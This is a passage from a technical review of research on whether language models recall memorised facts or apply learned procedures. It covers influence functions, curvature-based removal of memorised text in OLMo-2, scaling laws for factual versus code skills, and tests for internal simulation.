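Here θ is the model's parameters, f is the log-probability of the answer, and L(z, θ) is the model's loss on the document. The gradient ∇ gives the effect of a small change in each parameter, and the matrix H describes how sharply the total training loss curves as the parameters change. The last two factors, with the minus sign, estimate how the parameters would shift if the document had more weight. The first factor converts that shift into a change in the answer's log-probability.

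A model with a single parameter shows how close the estimate can be. Suppose training fits one number to ten data points by least squares, which gives their average, 50. If we add an eleventh point with the value 72, the formula predicts that the average will rise by (72 − 50)/10 = 2.2. The actual average rises by 2, to 52.

The estimate is much rougher for a language model. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so Grosse and colleagues used a simplified version that treats the layers as independent and covers only the feed-forward parameters. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of a large model, so in practice it estimates how the model would respond to a small change near its final parameters. Grosse and colleagues therefore expect it to miss the formation of complex circuits and large rearrangements inside the network.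 The switch from memorised answers to rotation in modular addition is one such change.

### Influence in small and large models

Grosse and colleagues found that the training documents with the most influence on a model's answers were related to those answers more abstractly as models grew. One question was about Natalia, who sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. For a model with 810 million parameters, a top-ranked document was a legal text about the clips on a lift. For the 52-billion-parameter model, one was a passage that added up and averaged how many friends four girls had. For simple factual questions, the 100 most influential documents often contained the information needed to answer, at every model size.

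The researchers made this comparison by reading examples and did not measure abstraction directly. They also set aside documents whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant and may have been errors of the method. Still, the shift from shared words to shared themes appeared in role-playing, programming and mathematics, and across languages.

Even in the large models, a document had a significant influence only if phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer. When the order was reversed, the influence fell to nearly zero. That would make sense if the model stored associations in one direction, as a table that maps keys to values does.

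### Documents with the answer and documents with the method

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used influence functions to compare factual recall with reasoning in two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, writing out its reasoning for the mathematical ones. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points. For every question, the researchers ranked the same 5 million training documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on the model's answer.

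| | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with the method in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The documents that showed the method were code or mathematical text that calculated a slope, usually with symbols or with numbers other than those in the question. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to others, whereas the influential documents mostly differed from one factual question to the next. This overlap was mostly absent among questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning, so similar wording does not explain it.

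The 35B model was asked more obscure questions, such as when the Beinecke Library opened, so the drop from 55 to 30 per cent does not show that larger models depend less on stored facts.

The biggest weakness is that the 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to individual steps for at least 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, yet the documents with those answers did not reach the top 500. This evidence is less convincing for simple steps such as 7 − 4 = 3. If a model had memorised that answer from thousands of documents, each would have only a small influence, and possibly none would rank highly.

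The slope results are stronger evidence of generalisation, because the same documents helped with different numbers. But they do not show whether the model learned a single procedure from those documents or a collection of heuristics like those Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic.

### Checking influence by retraining

Researchers disagree about how far to trust these rankings. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tested. They attribute this to errors in approximating H, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning and, more fundamentally, the fact that a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour.

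In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test on GPT-2-style models. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that expressed a certain fact or grammatical pattern. For the test items that only the first model got right, they checked whether influence functions picked out the removed sentences. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the pattern, compared with at most 35 per cent for facts.

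In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two names, and 19 per cent mentioned both. The experiments with deleted documents suggest that some of the one-name sentences may have helped the model. But if influence functions often miss the sentences that state a fact, the figures of 55 and 30 per cent in the Command R study may be too low, and the study may also have missed some answers to the mathematical questions.

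Retraining gives more support to the idea that models learn rules from related examples. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained transformers with 67 million parameters on Wikipedia and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each, they set aside the sentences that directly contained it and selected the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus. Retraining without these sentences reduced accuracy by a median of 12 percentage points more than removing similar sentences at random. The selected sentences often shared part of the phenomenon's structure, and shared vocabulary mattered less. The models therefore learned about a construction partly from sentences that did not contain it, which storing examples of it would not explain.

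*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tested the effect of adding data rather than removing it. Training models on abstract algorithmic tasks before ordinary text improved their later training on language, code and mathematics. This supports the view that examples of a method can be useful well beyond the cases they cover, but it does not identify the mechanism the models acquired.

### Answers that no document contained

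Some answers cannot have come from the training text because nobody had found them. Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and mathematicians long believed that grid-like arrangements were essentially the best possible. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved this with an infinite family of better arrangements. The model may still have retrieved much of what went into the disproof. Alon, Bloom and colleagues write in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that the argument relies crucially on ideas traceable to earlier mathematicians. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom cite Terence Tao's description of a spectrum from reproducing a published solution to recombining known techniques, and note that a given proof can be hard to place on it. Trial and error can contribute too. Tsoukalas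 and colleagues report in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) that an AI agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, and that a basic system alternating between a language model's attempts and a proof checker could repeat those successes. Even when a proof is new, each step could therefore come from a remembered theorem, a learned procedure or a lucky attempt that passed the checker.

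## Separating recitation from general abilities in a model's weights

Researchers can find memorised content in a model's weights, remove it, and test which abilities suffer. If a model does arithmetic or logic by recalling memorised content, removing that content should damage those abilities. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the AI interpretability company Goodfire ran this test on OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025).

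### Sharp for one text, flat on average

After training, most small changes to a model's weights raise its loss, but some raise it much faster than others. A direction is a combination of changes to many weights, and its curvature measures how steeply the loss rises along it. A small step of size ε along a direction with curvature c raises the loss by about ½cε².

Earlier research found that the loss on a single memorised text is sharply curved with respect to the model's weights. Reciting a text exactly depends on precise weights, so even a slight change can break it, while a general skill usually tolerates larger changes.

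Merullo and colleagues average the loss over many texts, which makes directions used for recitation flatter than those used for general abilities, even though they are sharper on the texts they recite. Suppose there are 1,000 texts, and the model uses one direction only to recite one of them. The curvature along that direction might be 200 for that text and 0 for the other 999, for an average of 0.2. A direction that helps with grammar might have a curvature of 5 for every text, and so an average of 5. The recitation direction then has 40 times the curvature of the grammar direction on its own text, but only one twenty-fifth of it on average. Different memorised texts use different directions, so their high curvatures do not accumulate in any one direction.

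The researchers first checked this on image classifiers, where they could control what the network memorised. They gave 10 per cent of the training images random labels, which the network could learn only by memorising. After they removed flat directions from two layers, the network gave 3.5 per cent of these images their random label, down from 81.6 per cent, and 66.5 per cent their true label, up from 10.5 per cent. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. The network already had the general ability to classify images, but the memorised labels had overridden it.

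### Removing the flat components

Calculating the curvature exactly is impractical for a large model. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has a million weights, and a table of how every pair of them jointly affects the loss would have a trillion entries. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which replaces this table with two much smaller ones. One describes common patterns in the vectors that enter the weight matrix. The other describes how sensitive the loss is to changes in the vectors that leave it. The researchers estimated both tables from about 20 million tokens of OLMo's training mixture.

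The first table yields a set of perpendicular input directions vⱼ, each with a strength μⱼ. The second yields output directions uᵢ, each with a sensitivity λᵢ. Each pair of vⱼ and uᵢ defines one component of the weight matrix, and that component adds uᵢ to the output when vⱼ is present in the input. Its estimated curvature is λᵢμⱼ, so a component is flat if its input pattern is rare or weak, or if its output rarely affects the loss.

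To edit a matrix, the researchers rank its components from most to least curved. They keep components from the top of the list until these account for 60 per cent of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero:

W_edited = Σ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) uᵢvⱼᵀ, summed over the pairs (i, j) that they keep

The number in brackets is the amount of each component in the original matrix W. The best results came from editing two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 32-layer model. The calculation needs no list of memorised passages, although the researchers used one to choose the layers and the threshold.

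For this list, they collected 1,000 passages from the training corpus that the model could continue exactly for 48 tokens. They used half of the passages to choose the settings for the edit and the other half to test it. On the test half, exact recitation fell from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent. They also tested the edit on 512 historical quotations not used to choose the settings. The model completed 16.1 per cent of these exactly, down from 99.9 per cent before the edit, or 23.8 per cent if near-copies are included.

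The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, which is the loss expressed as a number of equally likely choices, rose from 19.0 to 22.8, an increase in loss of about a quarter of a bit per token.

An existing method, BalancedSubnet, uses a list of memorised passages to learn which weights to switch off. It cut recitation of corpus passages to 6.0 per cent, but the model still completed 60 per cent of the quotations. The flat components therefore seem to hold memorised text in general, including passages that nobody had listed. However, a standard matrix decomposition that ignores curvature can also find such components. Removing the weakest components in that decomposition cut recitation to 3.0 per cent on corpus passages and 17.5 per cent on quotations.

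The best layers to edit may not be the ones that store the text. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* found that the lower layers of the Pythia models were the most involved in memorising and forgetting. Yang (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, likewise places knowledge mainly in lower layers and reasoning in higher ones. Layers 23 to 25 are well above the middle of OLMo-2 7B, so the edit may interrupt recitation between the layers that store the text and the output.

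### Which abilities survived

Merullo and colleagues then gave the edited model a range of standard tests.

| Kind of task | Share of original score kept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 95–106% | Boolean expressions: 76.4% before, 81.2% after |
| Questions with the source supplied | 93–99% | TriviaQA with a Wikipedia page: 76.0%, then 72.0% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% | TriviaQA without the page: 78.0%, then 64.8% |
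| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K word problems: 67.5%, then 44.7% |
| Recitation | 3–16% | Corpus passages: 99.9%, then 3.4% |

The model lost 13 percentage points on the version of TriviaQA that requires recalling the answer, but only 4 on the version that includes the answer in the prompt, so most of the damage was to factual recall.

In mathematics, the edited model's errors were often in the calculation itself. In one question, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same working as the original and correctly found 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Its scores on a set of harder exam questions fit this pattern, falling from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent in mathematics but staying at about 26 per cent in computer science. Among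 27 reasoning tasks in another collection, the score for counting objects fell the most, from 62.4 to 39.6 per cent.

General damage to the model does not explain this pattern. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more, to 23.6, but the edited model still solved 61.0 per cent of the GSM8K problems. Before any edit, arithmetic inputs also activated the flat components unusually strongly, as memorised passages did.

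The results provide little evidence about simulation-like computation. The same collection includes puzzles in which people swap objects and the model must work out who ends up with which. With three objects, the model scored 34.8 per cent before the edit and 37.2 per cent after it. Guessing would score about 33 per cent, so the model could not do the task even before the edit, and the scores cannot show whether the edit harms this kind of computation.

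### Memorised sums or rarely used machinery

Merullo and colleagues leave open two explanations for the damage to arithmetic. The model may have memorised many sums, which the edit deleted along with the memorised text. Or it may calculate with precise mechanisms that few of its training texts require. Goodfire's plain-language account of the work, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, compares the result to people's reliance on memorised multiplication tables, which suggests the first explanation.

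But average curvature depends on how many texts use a component, whatever the component does. Most web text contains no sums, so even a perfect procedure for addition could have low curvature, while a stored fact that many texts mention should have high curvature. The results for facts fit this explanation. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 kinds of fact, and accuracy on the most common kinds, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies, among the rarest kinds, fell by 78 per cent. (The ranking from common to rare came from an earlier OLMo model and only approximates frequency.) A model presumably looks up both kinds of fact, yet the edit removed mainly the rare ones. The edit separates rarely used content from widely used content, which only partly matches the division between lookup and algorithm.

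Rarely used machinery seems the likelier explanation, because there is evidence that pretrained models add by combining number vectors and small digit tables. That machinery would still include some lookup.

*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026) examined the curvature account in small networks, where each layer's curvature could be calculated without K-FAC. One was an image classifier that had to memorise 500 images of random noise. When the researchers kept only the 45 most curved directions in its first layer, it classified real images almost as well as before but got less than 30 per cent of the noise images right. In the last layer, no cut-off separated the ability to classify real images from the memorisation of noise.

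A second experiment used small transformers that had to work out a hidden linear rule from examples in the prompt. When the training data contained only a few rules, the transformers first learned to handle new rules, then got worse at it as they memorised the ones in the data. Removing flat directions from one feed-forward layer recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules, while the same edit to an attention layer only made performance worse. In this experiment, the flat directions did hold memorised content, and removing it uncovered a more general method.

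Bernstein and colleagues also found that, in a linear model simple enough to solve exactly, a real pattern that is too weak becomes mixed up with the directions that hold memorised noise. An edit that removes the noise also removes the useful pattern. This is a reason for caution about arithmetic, which could be such a pattern in a model trained mostly on prose.

The data used to measure curvature also matters. In a classifier trained on some wrong labels, Bernstein and colleagues separated memorised from general content much better when they measured curvature only on correctly labelled images. Measuring OLMo's curvature again on text made up entirely of sums could therefore help decide between the two explanations. If many sums share a procedure, the procedure's components should now rank near the top. If the model stores each sum separately, every component should still matter for only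 a few examples and remain flat. A network with a separate built-in lookup table would allow a cleaner test, since researchers could switch the table off.

Some mathematical ability can survive the loss of memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) studied Qwen2.5 models that appeared to have memorised leaked answers to mathematics tests. Resetting certain layers in a smaller Qwen2.5 model cut its correct answers on 38 leaked questions from 15 to 1. In the main experiments, accuracy on a test without leaked questions stayed at 70 per cent whichever layers the researchers altered. Resetting layers removed answers to whole problems, while the edit in OLMo also damaged the arithmetic inside a solution, so the two results are compatible.

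### A direction for reasoning and recall

Other researchers have looked for the balance between recall and reasoning in a model's activity, which changes with every question, instead of its fixed weights. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They recorded each model's running vector at the last token of a question, just before it began to answer, and calculated

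r = average vector for reasoning questions − average vector for recall questions

The reasoning questions included GSM8K word problems, and the recall questions included facts about people and places. In the middle layers, most reasoning questions fell toward one end of r and most recall questions toward the other. Programming tasks, which plausibly require both reasoning and recall, fell near the boundary. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to score exam questions from 0 (pure recall) to 1 (pure reasoning). These scores had a rank correlation with the questions' positions along r of 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B.

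Hong and colleagues tested whether the direction affects answers by adding a multiple of r to the model's activations. Pushing towards reasoning raised Llama's score on GSM8K from 49.0 to 53.1 per cent and Gemma 2 9B's score on reasoning-heavy exam questions from 29.2 to 44.7 per cent. The other gains on reasoning questions ranged from zero to 9.3 percentage points. Pushing the other way usually raised scores on recall questions. They decided which way to push for each set of questions and tuned the strength beforehand, so the gains do not show that a model would choose the right balance itself.

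The best evidence that the direction is related to memorisation comes from GSM-Symbolic, which takes 100 GSM8K problems and generates 50 versions of each with changes such as new numbers. Suppressing the direction hurt accuracy more on these variants than on the original problems, and slight suppression improved accuracy on the originals a little. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen some of the original problems in training and could answer them from memory.

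However, the labels describe what a question seems to require, and a model may answer a reasoning question from memory. Reasoning and recall questions also differ in subject and vocabulary. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) measured the effect of these differences using 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. In Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a single direction sorted 99.75 per cent of the questions correctly, but a classifier that used only word frequencies sorted 96 per cent correctly. The words in the questions could therefore account for nearly all of the separation.

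Nabi mainly questions whether the direction is stable. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a newly calculated direction still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but its cosine with the old direction averaged 0.453, an angle of about 63 degrees, and was only 0.173 in one middle layer. A direction found before such training may therefore not work well afterwards. The old and new directions were still related, since two random directions in the model's 1,024 dimensions would typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

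Nabi compared one small model with one further-trained version and did not test whether pushing along the old direction still changed the answers. The rotation therefore does not contradict the steering results of Hong and colleagues for the models they tested, but it makes comparing the amount of recall in different models by their position along one fixed direction harder.

### Comparing model sizes

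Merullo and colleagues also edited OLMo-2 1B. Exact recitation fell from 98.5 to 2.8 per cent on corpus passages and to 27.7 per cent on quotations, while perplexity rose from 23.2 to 26.5. More quotations survived than in the 7B model, but perplexity also rose by a smaller proportion (14 per cent instead of 20), so the 1B edit may simply have been gentler. The researchers chose the settings for each model separately and tested the models on different passages, because each had memorised different ones. Even with identical settings, two model sizes would be too few to establish a trend. The detailed scores for logic, facts and arithmetic cover only the 7B model, so they don't show whether arithmetic depends less on flat components as models grow.

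Yang compared 15 models, treating each answer as retrieved knowledge that the model then adjusts by reasoning. Larger models were better at both stages, but knowledge improved more. This fits the idea that extra parameters are especially useful for storage. But the retrieval stage may include some computation, since a model can add two numbers before it has written any reasoning.

Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, argues that the effect of a model's size on how it reasons varies by subject. The study compares Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on more than 25,000 written solutions. Its main measure is the number of dimensions needed to capture 95 per cent of the variation in a model's internal vectors. For law, this number fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one. For code it fell from 115 to 92, for science it barely changed, from 237 to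 235, and for mathematics it stayed at 501. Anderson describes the change in law as "crystallization", in which the larger model settles on a more uniform way of reasoning.

These numbers are weak evidence about reasoning. Anderson calculates the dimension from the vectors at the last token of each prompt, before the model starts writing its solution. The measure therefore describes how much the model's representations of the questions vary, and in the legal task those questions were Supreme Court opinions to be sorted into 14 subject areas. The number of questions also caps the result, so the 164 programming problems could not span more than 163 dimensions.

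The value of 501 is also suspicious, because it appears for law in the smaller model and for mathematics in both. A program that calculated only 500 dimensions and never reached 95 per cent could output 501 each time. If so, the dimension for mathematics might have changed a great deal while the reported value stayed the same. Anderson acknowledges that two model sizes from one family are not enough to distinguish a sudden transition from a gradual one. A drop in dimension also would not show which method the model uses, since both a lookup table and a procedure can produce vectors that vary in only a few ways.

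Li, Agrawal and colleagues connect geometry to memorisation more directly. They followed OLMo models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion through training. In both families, the variety of internal vectors first collapsed, then expanded, then became more compressed. Memorisation of short word sequences peaked during the expansion. Two models of different sizes may therefore differ in geometry partly because they have reached different stages of training.

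## Facts and code under a fixed training budget

Models of different sizes are hard to compare when they have also had different amounts of training. Researchers can address this by giving every model the same amount of training computation. A larger model then has to train on less text, so researchers can test which split between parameters and text best suits a given skill. A skill that relies on lookup should benefit from extra parameters, because every stored entry takes up space.

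### Choosing between parameters and text

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about

C ≈ 6ND

A training budget can be measured in FLOPs, or arithmetic operations. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs is enough to train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with a billion parameters on a billion tokens.

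The *compute-optimal* model is the one that reaches the lowest loss for a given budget. A smaller model has too few parameters to make good use of the text, and a larger one sees too little text. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, give the standard formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 along with a model called Chinchilla:

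L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset become. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little text. The fitted values imply that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, and developers often use a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. For the budget above, that gives about 220 million parameters and 4.5 billion tokens. A budget 500 times as large would allow 5 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens.

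### Different optima for facts and code

This optimum minimises the average loss on general text. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) tested whether individual skills have the same optimum. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. About 58 per cent of the training documents were rich in facts and 20 per cent contained code.

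They tested the models on 19 datasets of factual questions or programming tasks. One was SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages, but they removed the passages so the models had to answer from memory. For each dataset and budget, they found the model size with the lowest loss on the correct answers. They compared this size with the optimal size for general text that the developers of Llama 3 had published.

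Roberts and colleagues formed their hypothesis on nine datasets and checked it on the other ten. For a fixed training budget, the best model had more parameters for every factual dataset than for general text, and fewer parameters and more training data for every code dataset.

The training mix could have caused this, because it contained almost three times as much factual text as code. When code is a small share of the mix, a model needs more tokens in total to be trained on enough of it. To test this, the researchers trained 16 models on each of nine other mixes, varying the factual share from 22 to 85 per cent or the code share from 11 to 84 per cent. Increasing the share of relevant data raised the optimal model size for either skill, so the original mix partly explained why the best model for code was smaller and trained on more tokens. But at equal shares, factual questions still needed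 a larger model than code did, and their optimal model size also rose faster as the share grew.

A difference in storage needs would produce this pattern. More factual documents bring more facts, each of which needs space, while more code largely repeats the same rules. Roberts and colleagues likewise suggest that code is easier to compress. The gap was wider when they counted only Python datasets, and Python is a very common programming language. They suspect that small models compress rarer languages less well, but did not test this.

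The compute-optimal model size therefore depends on what the developer measures. The researchers compared three sets of validation text, held back from training to measure loss. Loss on the two sets from web pages tracked the results for factual questions, and loss on the set from code tracked the results for code. With the original training mix, the choice of set changed the optimal number of parameters by over 30 per cent at the smallest training budget and by over 10 per cent at the three largest.

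### What the optimum reveals about mechanism

The control experiment used only the smallest budget, because repeating it at the others would have required training well over 1,000 more models. The greater benefit of extra parameters for factual questions was also clearest at small budgets, so it may matter less in large commercial models. Code was a stand-in for reasoning, but programming also requires recall, such as remembering library function names.

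Even a large and stable difference would be indirect evidence. A skill might need many parameters because it involves many facts or because its procedures are complicated. Nor does a need for more text mean that a skill has little use for parameters. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on code alone, then tested their predictions at a larger budget:

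| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Loss on unseen code |
|---|---|---|
| 6.37 billion | 20 | 0.2568 |
| 2.27 billion | 150 | 0.2538 |
| 1.34 billion | 424 | 0.2585 |

The best model used far more text per parameter than the usual rule recommends. Too little code in the mix can't be the reason, since all the training text was code. But extra parameters also lowered the loss more on code than on ordinary text. Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at combining simple constructs into algorithms, and that code is so repetitive that a model must train on a lot of it to see anything new. If they are right, repetition partly explains why the best model used so much text per parameter.

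### Recall of rare facts

Studies of finished models show more directly that factual recall depends on size. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from fields with millions of publications to specialities with fewer than 50. An automated system checked each reference's title, authors, year and other details against databases. For 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the results fitted

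quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Size and topic explained 60 per cent of the variation across the four model families, and 74 to 94 per cent within each family. In three of the families, ten times as many parameters raised quality by 0.22 to 0.24. Ten times as many publications raised it by only about 0.08. The number of publications is a rough guide to repetition, however, because a larger field also has more separate papers to remember.

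In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions that ranged from easy ones to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. Some of this increase comes from how Li chose the questions, discarding those that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong.

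Models that recalled one fact about something did not always recall another. For obscure places and institutions, they gave the right name 30 per cent of the time and the right founding or opening year 26 per cent of the time. For prominent ones, they gave the right name 73 per cent of the time and the right year 47 per cent. Texts that mention a famous bridge usually repeat its name but seldom say when it opened. Lookup should produce this pattern, because each fact has to be repeated in the training data for a model to learn it.

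A wrong answer doesn't prove that the entry is missing, though. Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it in a context like the original article. By this measure, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but they failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent when asked directly. Writing out their reasoning first reduced these failures to 11 or 12 per cent. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) likewise found that reasoning improved recall in every model and dataset tested, with larger gains for less capable models.

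Some lookups therefore seem to need computation to find the right entry. The context may also help a model guess a fact it has not stored, so the storage figures could be too high. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models were missing far fewer facts but still often failed to recall facts they had stored. Extra parameters appear to improve storage more than recall. Reasoning cannot supply an arbitrary fact that the model never stored, which may be why Li found no benefit from it on the most obscure questions.

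### Small models with long training

Developers often train small models far beyond the compute-optimal point because small models are cheaper to run. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens uses about 1,900 tokens per parameter, more than 90 times the usual rule of about 20.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues calculated how the optimum changes when the compute budget also covers repeated attempts at a question. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With the compute that a large model uses for one attempt, a model a tenth of its size can make ten. If the small model has a 10 per cent chance of success each time, it succeeds at least once 65 per cent of the time. The calculation favoured much smaller models with much longer training, and the researchers' models trained this way outperformed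 the usual compute-optimal ones. But repeated attempts are useful only if something can pick out the right answer. A program can often be run against tests, but a user who gets ten guesses at a bridge's opening year still doesn't know which one is right.

Small models have also improved greatly over time. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) describes a rise in "capability density", which compares a model's actual size with the size a reference model would need to match its score. The estimated density of the best models doubled about every 3.3 months. Li tested whether recall had improved in the same way by estimating how much scores rose per month for models of a fixed size:

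| Test | Open models | Percentage points per month |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 30 | +1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro, harder exam questions | 25 | +0.82 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 30 | +0.58 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 10 | +0.03 |
| Li's factual questions | 93 | +0.09 |

Scores that depend more on reasoning have risen much faster than recall of rare facts. In an analysis of 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, recall rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Based on the density trend, the expected rise was 1.29 points a month.

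The flat trend is more reliable than some of Li's other results. In *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) checked the first version of Li's study and flagged 9.4 per cent of the questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting these and a scoring problem cut the estimated size of the leading closed models from about 10 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. But recall at a fixed size stayed flat in every check, including those that allowed for differences between developers and model families.

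The rise in reasoning scores is harder to interpret. Developers reported their own scores on the four public tests and may have chosen training data with such tests in mind. Many newer models also write long solutions before they answer, which uses more computation with the same number of parameters. The trend shows that small models can now do more, but some of the improvement may come from these longer solutions.

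Across model sizes, reasoning depends less on parameter count than factual recall does, though it still benefits from more parameters. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that knowledge scores rose more consistently with size than reasoning scores, and that Gemma3-4B and Qwen2.5-3B already reasoned competitively. In Li's tests, several small Qwen models recalled only as many rare facts as would be expected of models 30 to 40 per cent of their size. Training choices can evidently give a small model good reasoning without much factual recall. Yang found that most of the improvement in reasoning came between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, largely because the bigger models overthought less. Even so, *Where Larger Models Excel* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B beat Qwen3-8B by an average of 6.43 per cent on reasoning tests.

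Synthetic training data, written by other models, could in principle shift a model further from storing facts toward learning procedures, because it can supply many worked examples and few incidental facts. *Procedural Pretraining* found that abstract exercises improved later learning, which supports this idea but does not establish how much factual storage a model can give up before its reasoning suffers.

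### The "cognitive core"

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, argues in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that pretraining does two unrelated things. It fills a model with knowledge, and it develops the circuits that let the model solve problems. Karpathy proposes separating the two by removing much of the knowledge and keeping the rest of the model as a "cognitive core", which would recognise when it did not know a fact and look it up elsewhere. In a post quoted in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM Cognitive Deficits*, Karpathy gives the core's size as a few billion parameters, but suggests in the interview that one billion could be enough.

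Karpathy argues that today's models are large because most web text is poor, and "most of that compression is memory work instead of cognitive work". Large models could help select better training data, and a small model could then learn from a larger one through distillation. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments give some support to his point about data quality, since junk text sharply reduced the number of useful facts their models stored. Patel asked why the core should need even a billion parameters, given that an open model with 20 billion now outperforms the original GPT-4, which was reportedly many times larger. Karpathy replied that a model needs some basic knowledge because it cannot think well if it has to look everything up.

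The main dispute is over how much knowledge counts as basic. Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, argues that people learn methods of reasoning from concrete examples, and that removing those examples from a model might remove the methods too. Broad abstractions may also need many parameters, so a small model might represent only dogs where a larger one also represents animals and pets.

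Experiments inside models partly support each side. After Merullo and colleagues edited their model to stop recitation, it could still do logic and answer from a supplied page, as a cognitive core would have to, but it got worse at arithmetic. In Wang and colleagues' networks, the rule for combining two facts worked only when the upper layers had stored the second fact. A core might avoid that problem by reading its facts from a document in the prompt.

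Goedecke also objects on practical grounds that even if a small core becomes very capable, larger models may stay ahead of it and users may keep choosing them. Small models already outperform GPT-3.5, which people once imagined would transform phones, but most users still prefer to send their questions to a larger model.

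## Board games, street maps and orbits, and whether models simulate them

To study simulation, researchers train networks on records of systems whose full state they know at every moment, such as the moves of a board game, the turns of a taxi ride or the positions of a planet. They then test whether the network, which sees only the record, has learned to represent the system behind it. Facts and sums are poorly suited to this, because nobody can write down the full state of whatever an ordinary text describes.

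### Four tests for simulation

If simulation means keeping an internal state of a system and updating it, four tests follow.

- *Readable state:* a simple probe can read the system's state from the network's activity, and does much better than the same probe on an untrained network.
- *Causal use:* when an experimenter changes the state inside the network, the predictions change to fit.
- *Correct updating:* the state is right after any legal series of events, including unusual ones. Two histories that lead to the same situation should also lead to the same predictions.
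- *Transfer:* the same state helps with new questions about the system.

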